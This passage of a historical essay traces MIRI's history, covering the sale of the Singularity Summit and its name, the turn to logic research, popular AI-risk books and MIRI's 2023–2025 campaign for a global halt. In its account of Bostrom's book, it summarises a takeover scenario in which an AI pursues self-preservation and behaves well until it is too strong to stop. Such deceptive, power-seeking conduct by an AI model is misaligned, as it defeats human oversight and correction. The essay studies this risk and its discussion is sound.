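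Ordinary inexperience also explains much of this. One commenter had watched two Wikimedia organizations and an Australian music association take years to turn from groups of enthusiasts into competent charities, and thought the Institute had been quite normal.

### Karnofsky changes his mind

On 6 September 2016 Karnofsky published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. The first was the risk from advanced AI. By then he ran the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization that had grown out of GiveWell. A longer version, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains how his views changed.

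In 2012 he assumed that any really important subject would have experts. AI experts were ignoring the Institute, so he presumed they had strong arguments against it, and his best guess was that these arguments concerned tools and agents. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he began to meet people who worked in the field. Most of their colleagues had no such arguments, and had either never taken an interest in the question or were afraid of looking unserious if they did.

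Bostrom's *Superintelligence* settled much of the matter for Karnofsky in 2014. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, only clearer and more careful, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss it. Instead, the book got a great deal of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read made his argument about tools. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and he thought this might make an agent much easier to build than a tool.

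His opinion of the people had improved as well. In January 2014, while he was getting to know Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky better, he had a talk with them that was published as *Conversation on existential risk*. He came to believe that MIRI's key staff expected to show that their scenarios had a fair probability, at least 1 or 10 per cent, and did not rely on infinitesimal ones. He mentioned that he now shared a house with Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, and thought his changed social circle had played a relatively minor part in the change. It may deserve a little more weight than he gave it.

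Karnofsky's revision vindicated the Institute's cause much more than its conduct before 2013. He withdrew the inference he had drawn from the experts' silence and lost most of his confidence in the distinction between tools and agents. He said that MIRI had since improved, in particular by dealing with some of his complaints about its lack of focus, but he did not say that he had been wrong about how it was run. Timelines likewise credits Muehlhauser with making it more professional, and dates its move from public outreach to mathematical research to 2013.

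Open Philanthropy later made a grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky was among those who made the decision. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* now lists both Open Philanthropy and the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have given at least $500,000. But MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's $1,627,000 under past supporters, meaning it has given less than $500 in the last five years.

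## The sale of the Summit and the name to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit and the Institute's name. Karnofsky had complained seven months earlier that the Institute spent most of its time on things other than AI, and the sale relieved it of the biggest of them. The sale also left the word "Singularity", which Kurzweil and the Institute had both used for years, with an organization he had co-founded.

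### The buyer

Singularity University took shape while Kurzweil and the Institute were still partners. According to *Singularity University*, an archived encyclopedia entry, its founders held an exploratory meeting in November 2007, two months after the second Summit, and a founding meeting at NASA's Ames Research Center in September 2008. Kurzweil was then on the Institute's board, at least nominally. In 2009 the university opened its campus on NASA's land at Moffett Field in California.

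In its tax return for 2011, which Siviq reproduces, Singularity University described the students on its summer programme as postgraduates and young professionals interested in fields such as biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. One group founded Matternet in 2011 to deliver goods by drone in countries with few good roads. Executives could take courses of about five days on how new technology would affect their businesses.

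Singularity University got its money from fees, sponsors and grants, and by 2012 its corporate partners included Google, Cisco, General Electric and Genentech. Its business seems to have been growing, since the payments it had received for things it had not yet delivered rose from $82,614 to $360,710 during 2011.

In 2012 Singularity University planned to convert from a non-profit to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. The new company, Singularity Education Group, took over "Singularity University" as a trade name in 2013. Three weeks before the Summit deal, Singularity University had also bought Singularity Hub, a news site about science and technology.

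The company raised $32 million from investors in 2018. That same year, Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations of sexual harassment, theft and discrimination there, and some faculty complained that the company focused too much on profit. It left the NASA site in 2019 and sold franchises in Brazil and Australia.

### What changed hands

According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Singularity University made the first approach in late 2011. The Institute decided to negotiate in mid-2012, around the time Karnofsky published his critique, but the offer had come about half a year before the critique.

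Singularity University's press release (2012) set out the main terms of the sale. The university acquired the conference, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute would continue under a name it had not yet chosen and help produce the Summit in "some succeeding years", though neither party said how many.

The Institute had only recently acquired the web address and had made it the main address of its website that summer. It kept using the address for a few months after the sale. By August 2013 Singularity University was running the site, according to Timelines.

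The Institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). It could not use that money for daily operations. This was a sensible protection against drift, though the team did not exist yet. On the day of the announcement, in MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), the Institute asked donors for another $115,000, which a group of supporters would match, and promised to try hard to recruit the mathematicians.

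Neither side published a price. The tax data on ProPublica list nothing from sales of assets in 2010 or 2011, $332,324 in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The data don't break down those sums, so it is unclear how much came from Singularity University.

Muehlhauser credited Vassar with making the conference worth buying, and called the sale the non-profit equivalent of a "successful exit", start-up founders' term for selling their company.

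### Two explanations of the sale

Rob Nail, Singularity University's chief executive, described the Summit as an asset that would "enrich our educational content and innovation pipeline". He planned to enlarge it to cover the eight subjects his organization already taught: AI and robotics, energy and the environment, biotechnology, medicine and neuroscience, computing and networks, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship, and design. If each subject had received equal time, AI and robotics together would have had an eighth of the programme, whereas AI and its risks took up half of the talks in 2012, by the rough count given earlier.

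Nail also said he was proud to support the Institute's "serious research on the implications of AI", but did not say whether he found its warning convincing. The release described Singularity University's goal as using fast-improving technology to solve humanity's greatest challenges. It did not mention that one of those technologies might be the greatest of them.

In the release, Muehlhauser tactfully said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, when the Institute was founded "to investigate the science and ethics of self-improving artificial intelligence". This description was generous, since the Institute was founded to build such an AI quickly. The release also gave two different accounts of who founded the Summit. It credited the Institute near the top and Kurzweil and Thiel near the bottom, and the second account made the purchase look more like Kurzweil recovering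 his own conference.

Muehlhauser gave his own supporters another explanation. He wrote that the Institute had spent 12 years mostly on building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He said it had enough supporters, and enough qualified researchers among them, to start hiring.

The figure of 12 years is too high by his own later account. He wrote in the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* that the Institute was only Yudkowsky, doing early research, until 2004, and that outreach took up most of its effort from 2006 to early 2013. That is about seven years, nearly the lifetime of the Summit.

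MIRI admitted in the outreach part of its *2013 in Review* that the decision to cut back on outreach had been conditional on the sale, and that it would have gone on running the Summit if the deal had failed. This is a bigger problem for the "mission accomplished" explanation, since a large enough movement would have given the Institute little reason to keep the conference. One possible reason is that the Summit roughly paid for itself, and a charity has no reason to close something that another organization will buy. But the timing of the turn to research depended on the buyer at least as much as on the size of the movement.

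### Choosing a duller name

The Institute announced on 30 January 2013 that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The agreement required a new name to prevent confusion with Singularity University, but the Institute chose the name itself. According to the announcement, it did some market research first, and researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". They also pointed out that an organization's work can change while its name stays the same. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples of almost uninformative names.

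The name change was frame alignment for a different audience. "Singularity" had appealed to futurists, and the new name was meant to avoid putting off mathematicians and computer scientists.

Joshua Fox liked the change of name. In *The Singularity Wars* he recalled working for a software start-up that never used the phrase "artificial intelligence", even internally, though one of its founders had a doctorate in computer science. The phrase had been discredited since the early 1990s, when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed. The Institute had therefore dropped two embarrassing terms. His one complaint was that the new name would suit any AI laboratory, including one trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible.

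That complaint is fair if a vaguer name counts as dilution. But the name alone is a bad guide here, because MIRI's work became much narrower in the same months.

### Mathematics instead of a conference

The Institute had been doing "research, rationality training, and the Singularity Summit", according to its strategy for 2013 (MIRI, 2013), but was now doing only research. Rationality training had moved to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had developed inside the Institute and ran five workshops in 2012. Anna Salamon left the Institute to direct CFAR, which by January 2013 was a separate charity that covered its own costs.

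Several people who had worked on the Summit or on publicity left too. Amy Willey, who had organized the last three Summits, moved to Michigan. Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January because of the sale and the new approach to communications, according to MIRI's *March Newsletter*.

The new programme had started as an experiment in November 2012, the month before the sale. Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week in Berkeley working on a problem about machines that reason about themselves.

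Suppose an AI will rewrite its own program only if it can prove that the new version is safe. If the new version uses the same logic, the AI has to trust that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, so it can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

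The workshop made progress on a related problem. In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it would then contain a version of "this sentence is false". The four researchers replaced true and false with probabilities. They showed that a system can describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, as long as the description is never exact.

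The system must assign probability 1 to a sentence that amounts to "my probability is less than 1". If it assigned a lower probability, it would be certain that the sentence was true, and so would have to assign it probability 1. A probability of 1 would normally make the sentence false, but the system avoids the contradiction because it can never completely rule out that the probability is slightly below 1.

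In March MIRI thought that a similar method might get around Löb's theorem, but nobody had tried it yet. The new definition of truth was still far from a safe AI, but it attracted the sort of attention MIRI wanted. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist in mathematics, commented on a draft within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

One reason MIRI gave for choosing mathematics was that a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's beliefs about AI. The Summit had also relied on people who did not share the Institute's views, but they spoke about their own subjects, whereas people at a workshop worked on MIRI's problems.

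MIRI's other reasons were more practical. Very few people could do good research on strategy, and Bostrom was already writing a book that would explain the problem. MIRI also thought it was better at the mathematics of Friendly AI than anyone else, though hardly anyone else was working on it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Muehlhauser added that somebody had to begin making technical progress, "since no one else will", and that some insights into strategy would probably come only from doing the technical work.

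MIRI then held five workshops in 2013, with 35 researchers in all. Fifteen had doctorates, and three held university posts at the level of assistant professor or above. Muehlhauser's subjective impression was that MIRI had published about as much progress on Friendly AI that year as in 2000–2012 combined. The earlier total was small: a few non-technical works by Yudkowsky, some writing on decision theory, and three somewhat technical papers by others. Muehlhauser also admitted that the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and that the most progress came from people who already cared about Friendly AI.

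### How much of the money went to research?

The tax data give no share for research in either year, but the totals suggest what happened.

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Income from programmes | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Spending | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |

Spending fell by almost half. With the Summit and CFAR gone, research almost certainly took a larger share of the remaining budget, though the amount spent on it may not have risen much. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time employees, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Muehlhauser defended the ratio by arguing that administrators are easier to find than researchers and can save researchers a lot of time. By April 2014, three full-time researchers were working on Friendly AI.

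The claim to be doing "one thing" was also a little overstated, because MIRI was still doing outreach. Yudkowsky stayed on its payroll in 2013 while he took time off to write more chapters of his Harry Potter story, and MIRI gave more than 2,500 paperback copies of the opening chapters to schools, universities and companies. Muehlhauser's reason was that the story had become the most common answer when he asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI.

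Donors continued to support MIRI after the sale. In the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Muehlhauser reported growth of about 75 per cent, measured from March to March. He warned against making much of this, since some supporters had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating, and CFAR's donations were combined with the Institute's in 2012. A single gift of cryptocurrency from the programmer Jed McCaleb also made up $525,000 of the total. Without it, growth would have been between 15 and 20 per cent.

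Karnofsky had wondered in 2011 whether Thiel was supporting the Institute for the sake of the Summit. The sale gave Thiel a good opportunity to stop if that was his reason, but he donated $250,000 in that same period.

### The Summit under its new owner

Singularity University held no Summit in 2013 and had not scheduled another by the time Muehlhauser wrote his review of the year. MIRI had expected to help with the Summit for a couple of years, but it no longer set the dates. According to Timelines, Singularity University never continued the conference in its original form. EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference series, which Willey organized in some years, took on some of the Summit's character.

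Singularity University kept using the name for events abroad, with summits in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India in 2024 and 2025. The Indian summit covered AI, robotics and biotechnology, and 120 engineering, computing and business students attended. Nail's plan for a broader programme was carried out in a way, but as a series of events for local students and businesspeople rather than one large conference where the Institute could make its case.

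MIRI did not replace the audience it had given up. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at the Summit at about 1,000 and cited coverage in Time, Wired and The New York Times. In 2013 Muehlhauser and his colleagues gave six general talks on the dangers of superintelligence to audiences of 15 to 50, a total of 195 people by his estimates. MIRI also invited several well-known journalists to two events of its own, but neither led to a major story.

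### Separation, surrender or formality

Singularity University, which was becoming a for-profit company, acquired the conference, the web address and the word "Singularity", then stopped holding the conference. This could be read as a business buying a public warning and shelving it. In Coy and Hedeen's model, the stronger party appropriates a movement's language early on, which leads to worse things. Fox noticed that graduates of Singularity University had begun to say "I was at Singularity last week", the way people talk about Harvard, and took this as a sign that the word was finished.

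But warnings about AI had already been disappearing from the Summit while the Institute still owned it. Only one talk in 2012 was clearly about the danger. The Summit also doesn't seem to have been where MIRI found its most committed supporters. When MIRI asked roughly 35 of its larger donors how they had first heard of it, 21 named Yudkowsky's online essays and four named the Harry Potter story, so at most ten or so could have come through the Summit. The sample is somewhat biased because these donors were still giving after the Summit had gone, but the gap is large.

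MIRI's website traffic roughly doubled after it dropped the word "singularity" from its address. Singularity.org averaged 14,843 visitors a month in its eight months as the Institute's address, and its replacement, intelligence.org, averaged 28,613 a month during the rest of 2013.

MIRI's greater loss was press coverage and the chance to reach strangers. It expected the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose universities had a prestige it couldn't match, to take over that work. This was somewhat optimistic, since Muehlhauser had written in February that the Cambridge centre still had no funding. Yet by the time of MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), the list had grown to include the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, and MIRI was cutting its outreach further. About ten years later it returned to public campaigning,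 so it did not regard the work as permanently done.

Fox saw the sale less dramatically, as clearing up a confusion. He thought the Institute and Singularity University had "almost nothing to do with each other" apart from the word "singularity". He cited the economist Ronald Coase's argument that when transaction costs are low, a right will end up with whoever values it most. Singularity University built its business on the name, while the Institute was increasingly embarrassed by it. Fox even doubted that the company's courses had much to do with the singularity as Kurzweil defined it, because they covered the next few years of technology and Kurzweil's singularity was due around the 2040s. Muehlhauser disagreed in the comments, replying that the company helped people contribute to accelerating change, or at least "ride the wave".

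The alliance did have some substance, though. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Institute said it had grown into "a networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors involved in emerging technologies". This could almost describe Singularity University. Only months before it received the offer, an organization founded to work on one kind of AI was presenting itself as a meeting place for people interested in technology in general. The Summit was still affecting how the Institute saw its purpose, or at least how it promoted that purpose to others.

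That passage is also the best evidence that the sale made the Institute's aim more precise. Within 20 months the Institute had stopped calling itself a networking centre and was publishing open problems in mathematical logic. It kept its research programme and most of its donors, and it was paid for the Summit. The two sides remained on good enough terms that in 2013 Louie Helm, MIRI's deputy director, reviewed James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a book about the dangers of AI, for Singularity Hub, which Singularity University now owned. The review led to at least 60 sales of the book. The separation made MIRI's work more exact, but people outside its circle heard less from it for several years. It is less certain how much credit the Institute deserves for planning this, since it would have kept the Summit if nobody had wanted to buy it.

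### How nanotechnology lost its name

A group can lose control of its key word under much worse conditions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986), using it to mean machines that would build things molecule by molecule. He warned that some of these machines might copy themselves out of control. He and Christine Peterson, who later spoke at the first Summit, founded the Foresight Institute to prepare for this.

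In 2000 the American government announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It defined the field as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, so that chemists and materials scientists could apply for money for coatings, particles and new materials. Most of them had no interest in Drexler's machines. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and a leading advocate of the initiative, argued that the machines could never work, because a robot arm's fingers would be too fat to handle single atoms and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already assemble molecules precisely without them. In their published 2003 exchange, Smalley accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children.

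The funded field's treatment of Drexler comes much closer to co-optation than the sale of the Summit does. The field took over his word, and much of the public excitement he had created, while rejecting his programme and his warning. It had a motive to reject them because talk of runaway machines could endanger its budget. Nobody asked Drexler's permission or paid him. By 2013 the federal programme was spending about $1.5 billion a year. That year the Foresight Institute spent $166,908 on its programmes, and a related body, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, took in $2,194.

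Singularity University had no comparable reason to attack the Institute. It sold courses, did not compete for the same research grants, and could be polite about a danger it did not discuss much. The Institute also depended less on the word it gave up, because it had called its central problem "Friendly AI" since 2001 and kept that term after the sale. Drexler had to look for a replacement after losing his original term. He tried "molecular manufacturing", and in a 2013 book, published the year the Institute became MIRI, he called his idea "atomically precise manufacturing".

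## Popular books: how each presented the danger and the promise

After selling the Summit, MIRI had few ways to reach the public, and for the next ten years other people wrote the popular books about dangerous AI. Ray Kurzweil already had a large readership from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The documentary film-maker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention* in 2013, Nick Bostrom *Superintelligence* in 2014, Max Tegmark *Life 3.0* in 2017, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell *Human Compatible* in 2019. Kurzweil published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024. MIRI's own book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, followed in 2025.

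The table compares the books by the three tasks of framing, and its last column shows how much promise each author presented alongside the danger.

| Book | Problem | Remedy | Reason to act | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil (2005) | Biology limits people, and the technologies that could free them could also kill them | Keep innovating, ban very little, pay for defences | Readers may live to see the end of ageing | Most of the book |
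| Barrat (2013) | Companies and armies are building minds they won't be able to control | Public debate, and safety rules that developers agree among themselves | Survival | Very little |
| Bostrom (2014) | A superintelligence need not have goals that are good for people, and they may get only one try | Solve the control problem first, and cooperate instead of racing | Extinction, and the loss of a vast future | Enormous, if control succeeds |
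| Tegmark (2017) | People are building AI without deciding what future they want | Safety research and a wide public discussion | A say in the future of life | About as much as the danger |
| Russell (2019) | Researchers build machines that pursue fixed objectives | Machines that stay uncertain about what people want | Keeping both control and the benefits | Large, and mostly economic |
| Kurzweil (2024) | Much as in 2005 | Careful planning, and merging with AI | The Singularity is due by 2045 | Most of the book |
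| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Companies are growing minds that nobody understands | A worldwide halt | Otherwise everyone dies | Very little |

Publishers rarely release sales figures, so most evidence of a book's reach comes from bestseller lists and famous readers. *The Singularity Is Near* was a New York Times bestseller. *Superintelligence* ranked 17th on the Times list of bestselling science books in August 2014, and Barack Obama named *Life 3.0* among his favourite books of 2018.

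### How Kurzweil handled the danger

Kurzweil's 2005 book had a long chapter on the dangers. Much of it answered Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 that people should give up some lines of research. Kurzweil replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce a broad ban, that the work would continue in secret, and that the sick and the poor would lose the benefits. He was willing to give up a few narrow technologies, such as machines that can copy themselves in the open environment, and he wanted governments to spend much more on defences.

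In Kurzweil's scheme, each new technology guards against the one before it. Nanotechnology would protect people from engineered viruses, and AI would protect them from runaway nanotechnology. Kurzweil admitted that he had no technical defense against AI itself, because a greater intelligence would find its way around anything a lesser one designed. He discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI and repeated his warning that the first design has to be right.

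Kurzweil accepted the danger but recommended free markets, in which each small step has to win customers, rather than a slowdown. He also hoped that AI would pick up values such as liberty and tolerance from the society that built it, so he thought the best preparation was to practise those values now.

The best-known futurist book already included the Institute's warning, credited to Yudkowsky, a year before the first Summit, but the warning did not change what Kurzweil asked for. He reported the argument fairly but disagreed about the remedy, and nobody was pressing him for anything he could avoid by mentioning it. The case therefore seems only a little like the second stage of Coy and Hedeen's model, in which the stronger party takes over a movement's language without its programme.

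Kurzweil's reason is clearer in the 2024 book. He expects people to connect their brains to AI during the 2030s, so that "rather than AI being a competitor, it will become an extension of ourselves". If that happens in time, the question of a separate AI's goals hardly arises. But by his own dates, AI overtakes human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. The Institute's whole argument is about the years in between, when AI would be smarter than people but not yet part of them.

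In the sequel's introduction, Kurzweil warns in terms close to Yudkowsky's that "if we fail, our very survival is in question." A page later he assures readers that there are very promising ways to reduce the threats. He lists AI among the possible causes of a catastrophe, but his two examples are a pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. The chapter "Peril" takes up 20 of the book's 292 pages, while "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better" takes up 84. The jacket accurately describes the book as "fundamentally optimistic".

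### How Bostrom made control the condition

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl to help them build nests and look after their young. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. The others think that finding an owl will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. Bostrom dedicated the book to the doubtful sparrow.

Bostrom argued that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Whatever its goal, the mind would have the drives that Omohundro had described at the 2007 Summit, including self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. If the first superintelligence also gained a decisive lead over everyone else, its goal would shape the future. An AI told to make paperclips might turn the Earth into paperclips, and it would behave well until it was too strong to stop. Bostrom therefore expected catastrophe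 unless someone had solved the control problem beforehand, and he wrote that people facing an intelligence explosion are "like small children playing with a bomb".

He still wanted superintelligence despite all this. He estimated that the resources people could eventually reach in space would support at least 10^58 simulated human lives, each a century long. He wrote that if one teardrop stood for all the joy in one such life, the tears would refill the oceans every second for longer than the universe has existed.

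The number supports an argument for putting safety before speed, which Bostrom had made in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If civilisation can last a billion years once it has spread through space, waiting ten million years to start would waste 1 per cent of that future. Lowering the chance of ever spreading by one percentage point would waste the same amount on average. Even a century's delay is therefore trivial compared with a small improvement in safety, so Bostrom could promise more than Kurzweil did and still recommend patience.

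The conclusion reverses for someone who cares only about people now alive. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century, and a friendly superintelligence might save them, so each year of delay could mean many preventable deaths. Bostrom acknowledged in the book that this view favours speed. Kurzweil, who hopes to live long enough to become immortal, has the same reason to hurry, and so do many of his readers.

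### Barrat, Tegmark and Russell

Barrat was once enthusiastic about AI, and he credited an interview with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for changing his mind. Clarke told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, and that smarter creatures would steer it instead. Barrat also interviewed Yudkowsky and Vassar, so his book presented the Institute's warning, with almost none of the promise. It came out in the year the Institute stopped running conferences. The book does not seem to have reached as wide an audience as Bostrom's, though that may have had as much to do with Bostrom's Oxford professorship as with the message.

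Tegmark put more weight on choice. He described twelve futures, from an egalitarian utopia to one in which AIs keep humans in a kind of zoo, and invited readers to decide which they would prefer. His remedy for a badly chosen future was discussion, which people could enjoy without committing to give anything up. He was open about the danger, which he said came from AI's competence rather than malice, but a reader could finish his book feeling well informed and still not know what to oppose.

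Russell's *Human Compatible* was more exact about the remedy, and his standing was hard to dismiss because he had co-written the most widely used AI textbook. He proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. The book shows why the uncertainty helps with the example of a robot about to book a hotel for its owner. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. If it books without asking, the average result is +10. If it lets her switch it off, she will do so in the 40 per cent of cases where the value is negative, making the result zero. The other 60 per cent of cases average +30, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30, or +18, and the robot does better by its own standard if it leaves the off switch working.

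That advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it disappears once the robot is sure it knows what she wants, even if it is wrong. Still, an AI laboratory could work on this remedy without stopping AI development. Russell estimated the economic value of bringing everyone up to a comfortable standard of living at roughly $13,500 trillion, and presented safe design as the way to obtain it.

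### Did the promise widen the audience or sell the product?

A warning that offers no promise can leave people feeling helpless, as it did the anti-nuclear activists in Benford and Snow's review. Bostrom and Russell gave readers something to work towards, which made safety research an attractive career. The best-documented case is Karnofsky. The favourable reception of *Superintelligence* helped persuade him, while Barrat's darker book, published a year earlier, had not convinced him.

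But the promise also raised the value of what AI companies were trying to build. Someone who believes that the first superintelligence will decide the fate of 10^58 lives has a strong reason to want careful people to build it, and most people think that they and their friends are careful. Bostrom warned that teams in a race would skimp on safety to get ahead, and proposed that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity". But an AI company can put that phrase in its charter without changing what it does, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the company means it.

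Founders of AI companies and their investors were among Bostrom's readers, so the second effect is more than a theoretical worry. Both effects were probably real, but they worked on different people. The promise gave philosophers and grant-makers a reason to study the danger, and it led people with money and engineers to see the danger as a reason to build the technology first. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would be hard to do now because the readers who mattered most were a few dozen people with many other reasons for what they did.

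### MIRI asks everyone to stop

MIRI had spent the decade after 2013 mostly on research and talking to technical people. By December 2020 Soares had concluded that its main research push, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". MIRI was not short of money. At the end of 2024 it reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. In 2013 it had spent about $700,000.

Then ChatGPT made AI a subject of ordinary conversation. In March 2023 *Time* published an article by Yudkowsky, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which ended with the words "Shut it down." He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computing jobs that produce new AI models, and wanted governments to be willing to use force against countries that broke it. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum was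 appalled that such a prominent member of the community had called for strikes that might target nuclear powers.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research, and gave several reasons. GPT-4 was better than some MIRI staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in Time had been the site's most visited page for a week, and many readers without technical training had reacted sensibly to it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement that treated extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of nuclear war. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI thought its new policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than anything else.

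One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments for government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies would achieve more over the next few years than philosophical arguments for the public. Commenters raised the risk that people would stop listening to MIRI's other warnings if it staked its reputation on alignment being too hard to solve in time and researchers then made progress that looked real.

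In its May communications strategy, MIRI (2024) set out to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If they would not do so yet, MIRI asked them to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to stop later. The main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers and the general public. MIRI also wanted to keep talking to technical audiences, because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

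Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. She refused because many other organizations were already presenting a "watered-down version" in public while many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. In effect, she was accusing those organizations of co-optation. She was also making a judgement about which compromises MIRI could accept. A movement that wants a tax can settle for half of it, but MIRI thought that everyone would still die if AI development were only partly halted.

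MIRI still acknowledged the promise of smarter-than-human AI, but moved it to a footnote. There it wrote that never building such AI "would be tragic" and that people should build it once they know how to do so safely. The prospect of building it had been the reason for founding the organization in 2000.

### The book of 2025

The strategy had listed "a short, powerful book" among its projects. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, the post announcing the book, Soares wrote that many people who were alarmed about AI were afraid of sounding alarmist, and that he hoped to change that.

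Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make modern AI. Engineers grow it by adjusting billions of numbers until the output is good, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will have. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes but produced people who use contraception. They argue that a superintelligence grown in the same way would have strange aims and no use for humans. They call for a treaty under which international monitors would oversee any collection of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

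The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares drops the compromise the Institute had held to since about 2003, that building a superintelligence is dangerous but careful people should do it. As late as 2015, the Institute's successor still reserved the right to build one "as necessary". The book makes no exception for careful people, including Yudkowsky and Soares themselves. Its position is also hard for an AI company to adopt. A company can hire someone who has read Bostrom, or fund research on Russell's idea of machines that are uncertain about what people want, but it would have to stop being an AI company to do what Yudkowsky and Soares ask.

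The book reached number seven on the New York Times combined print and electronic non-fiction list and number eight in hardcover, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The lists rank books by that week's sales but don't give the number of copies sold. MIRI also noted that The New Yorker had named it one of the year's best books.

Reviewers disagreed sharply. The Guardian's review was favourable, while Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. The more useful criticism came from people who already took the danger seriously. Clara Collier, in the magazine Asterisk, found the book more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier writing, but less coherent. She argued that their case still depends on a sudden leap in capability, which they no longer defend at length. If AI improves gradually, developers can make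 mistakes with weaker systems and learn from them. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's comparison with evolution because AI developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their products and test them in advance.

Goertzel and Karnofsky had made much the same point about sudden leaps before 2013. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers that the leap matters less than it seems. At some point an AI becomes able to kill everyone, and a method that worked on every weaker AI then faces its first real test. That is true however gradual the progress, though slower progress would surely give people better evidence about whether the method would work. The title doesn't reflect that difference, and "everyone dies" is a stronger claim than the argument needs to justify stopping.

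### What moves the public

Two recent studies suggest that extinction is a poor subject for getting ordinary people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) published the first, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, weeks after the book came out. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 messages they had written about AI, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages picked at random and chose the most and the least compelling, so each message came up three or four times per person.

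Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second, and existential risk last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

This method is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate highly. It can't show whether a message works, because something has to come last even if every message is persuasive. It also records what people find compelling, not what they do. In the researchers' own focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. Most of the team worked for organizations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they had a theory to confirm.

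The theory is that people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through bombing.

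The second study was a randomised trial by Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements. In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to divide about 1,600 participants into eight groups. The trial it completed in March 2026 had 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong post by a technology entrepreneur. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act.

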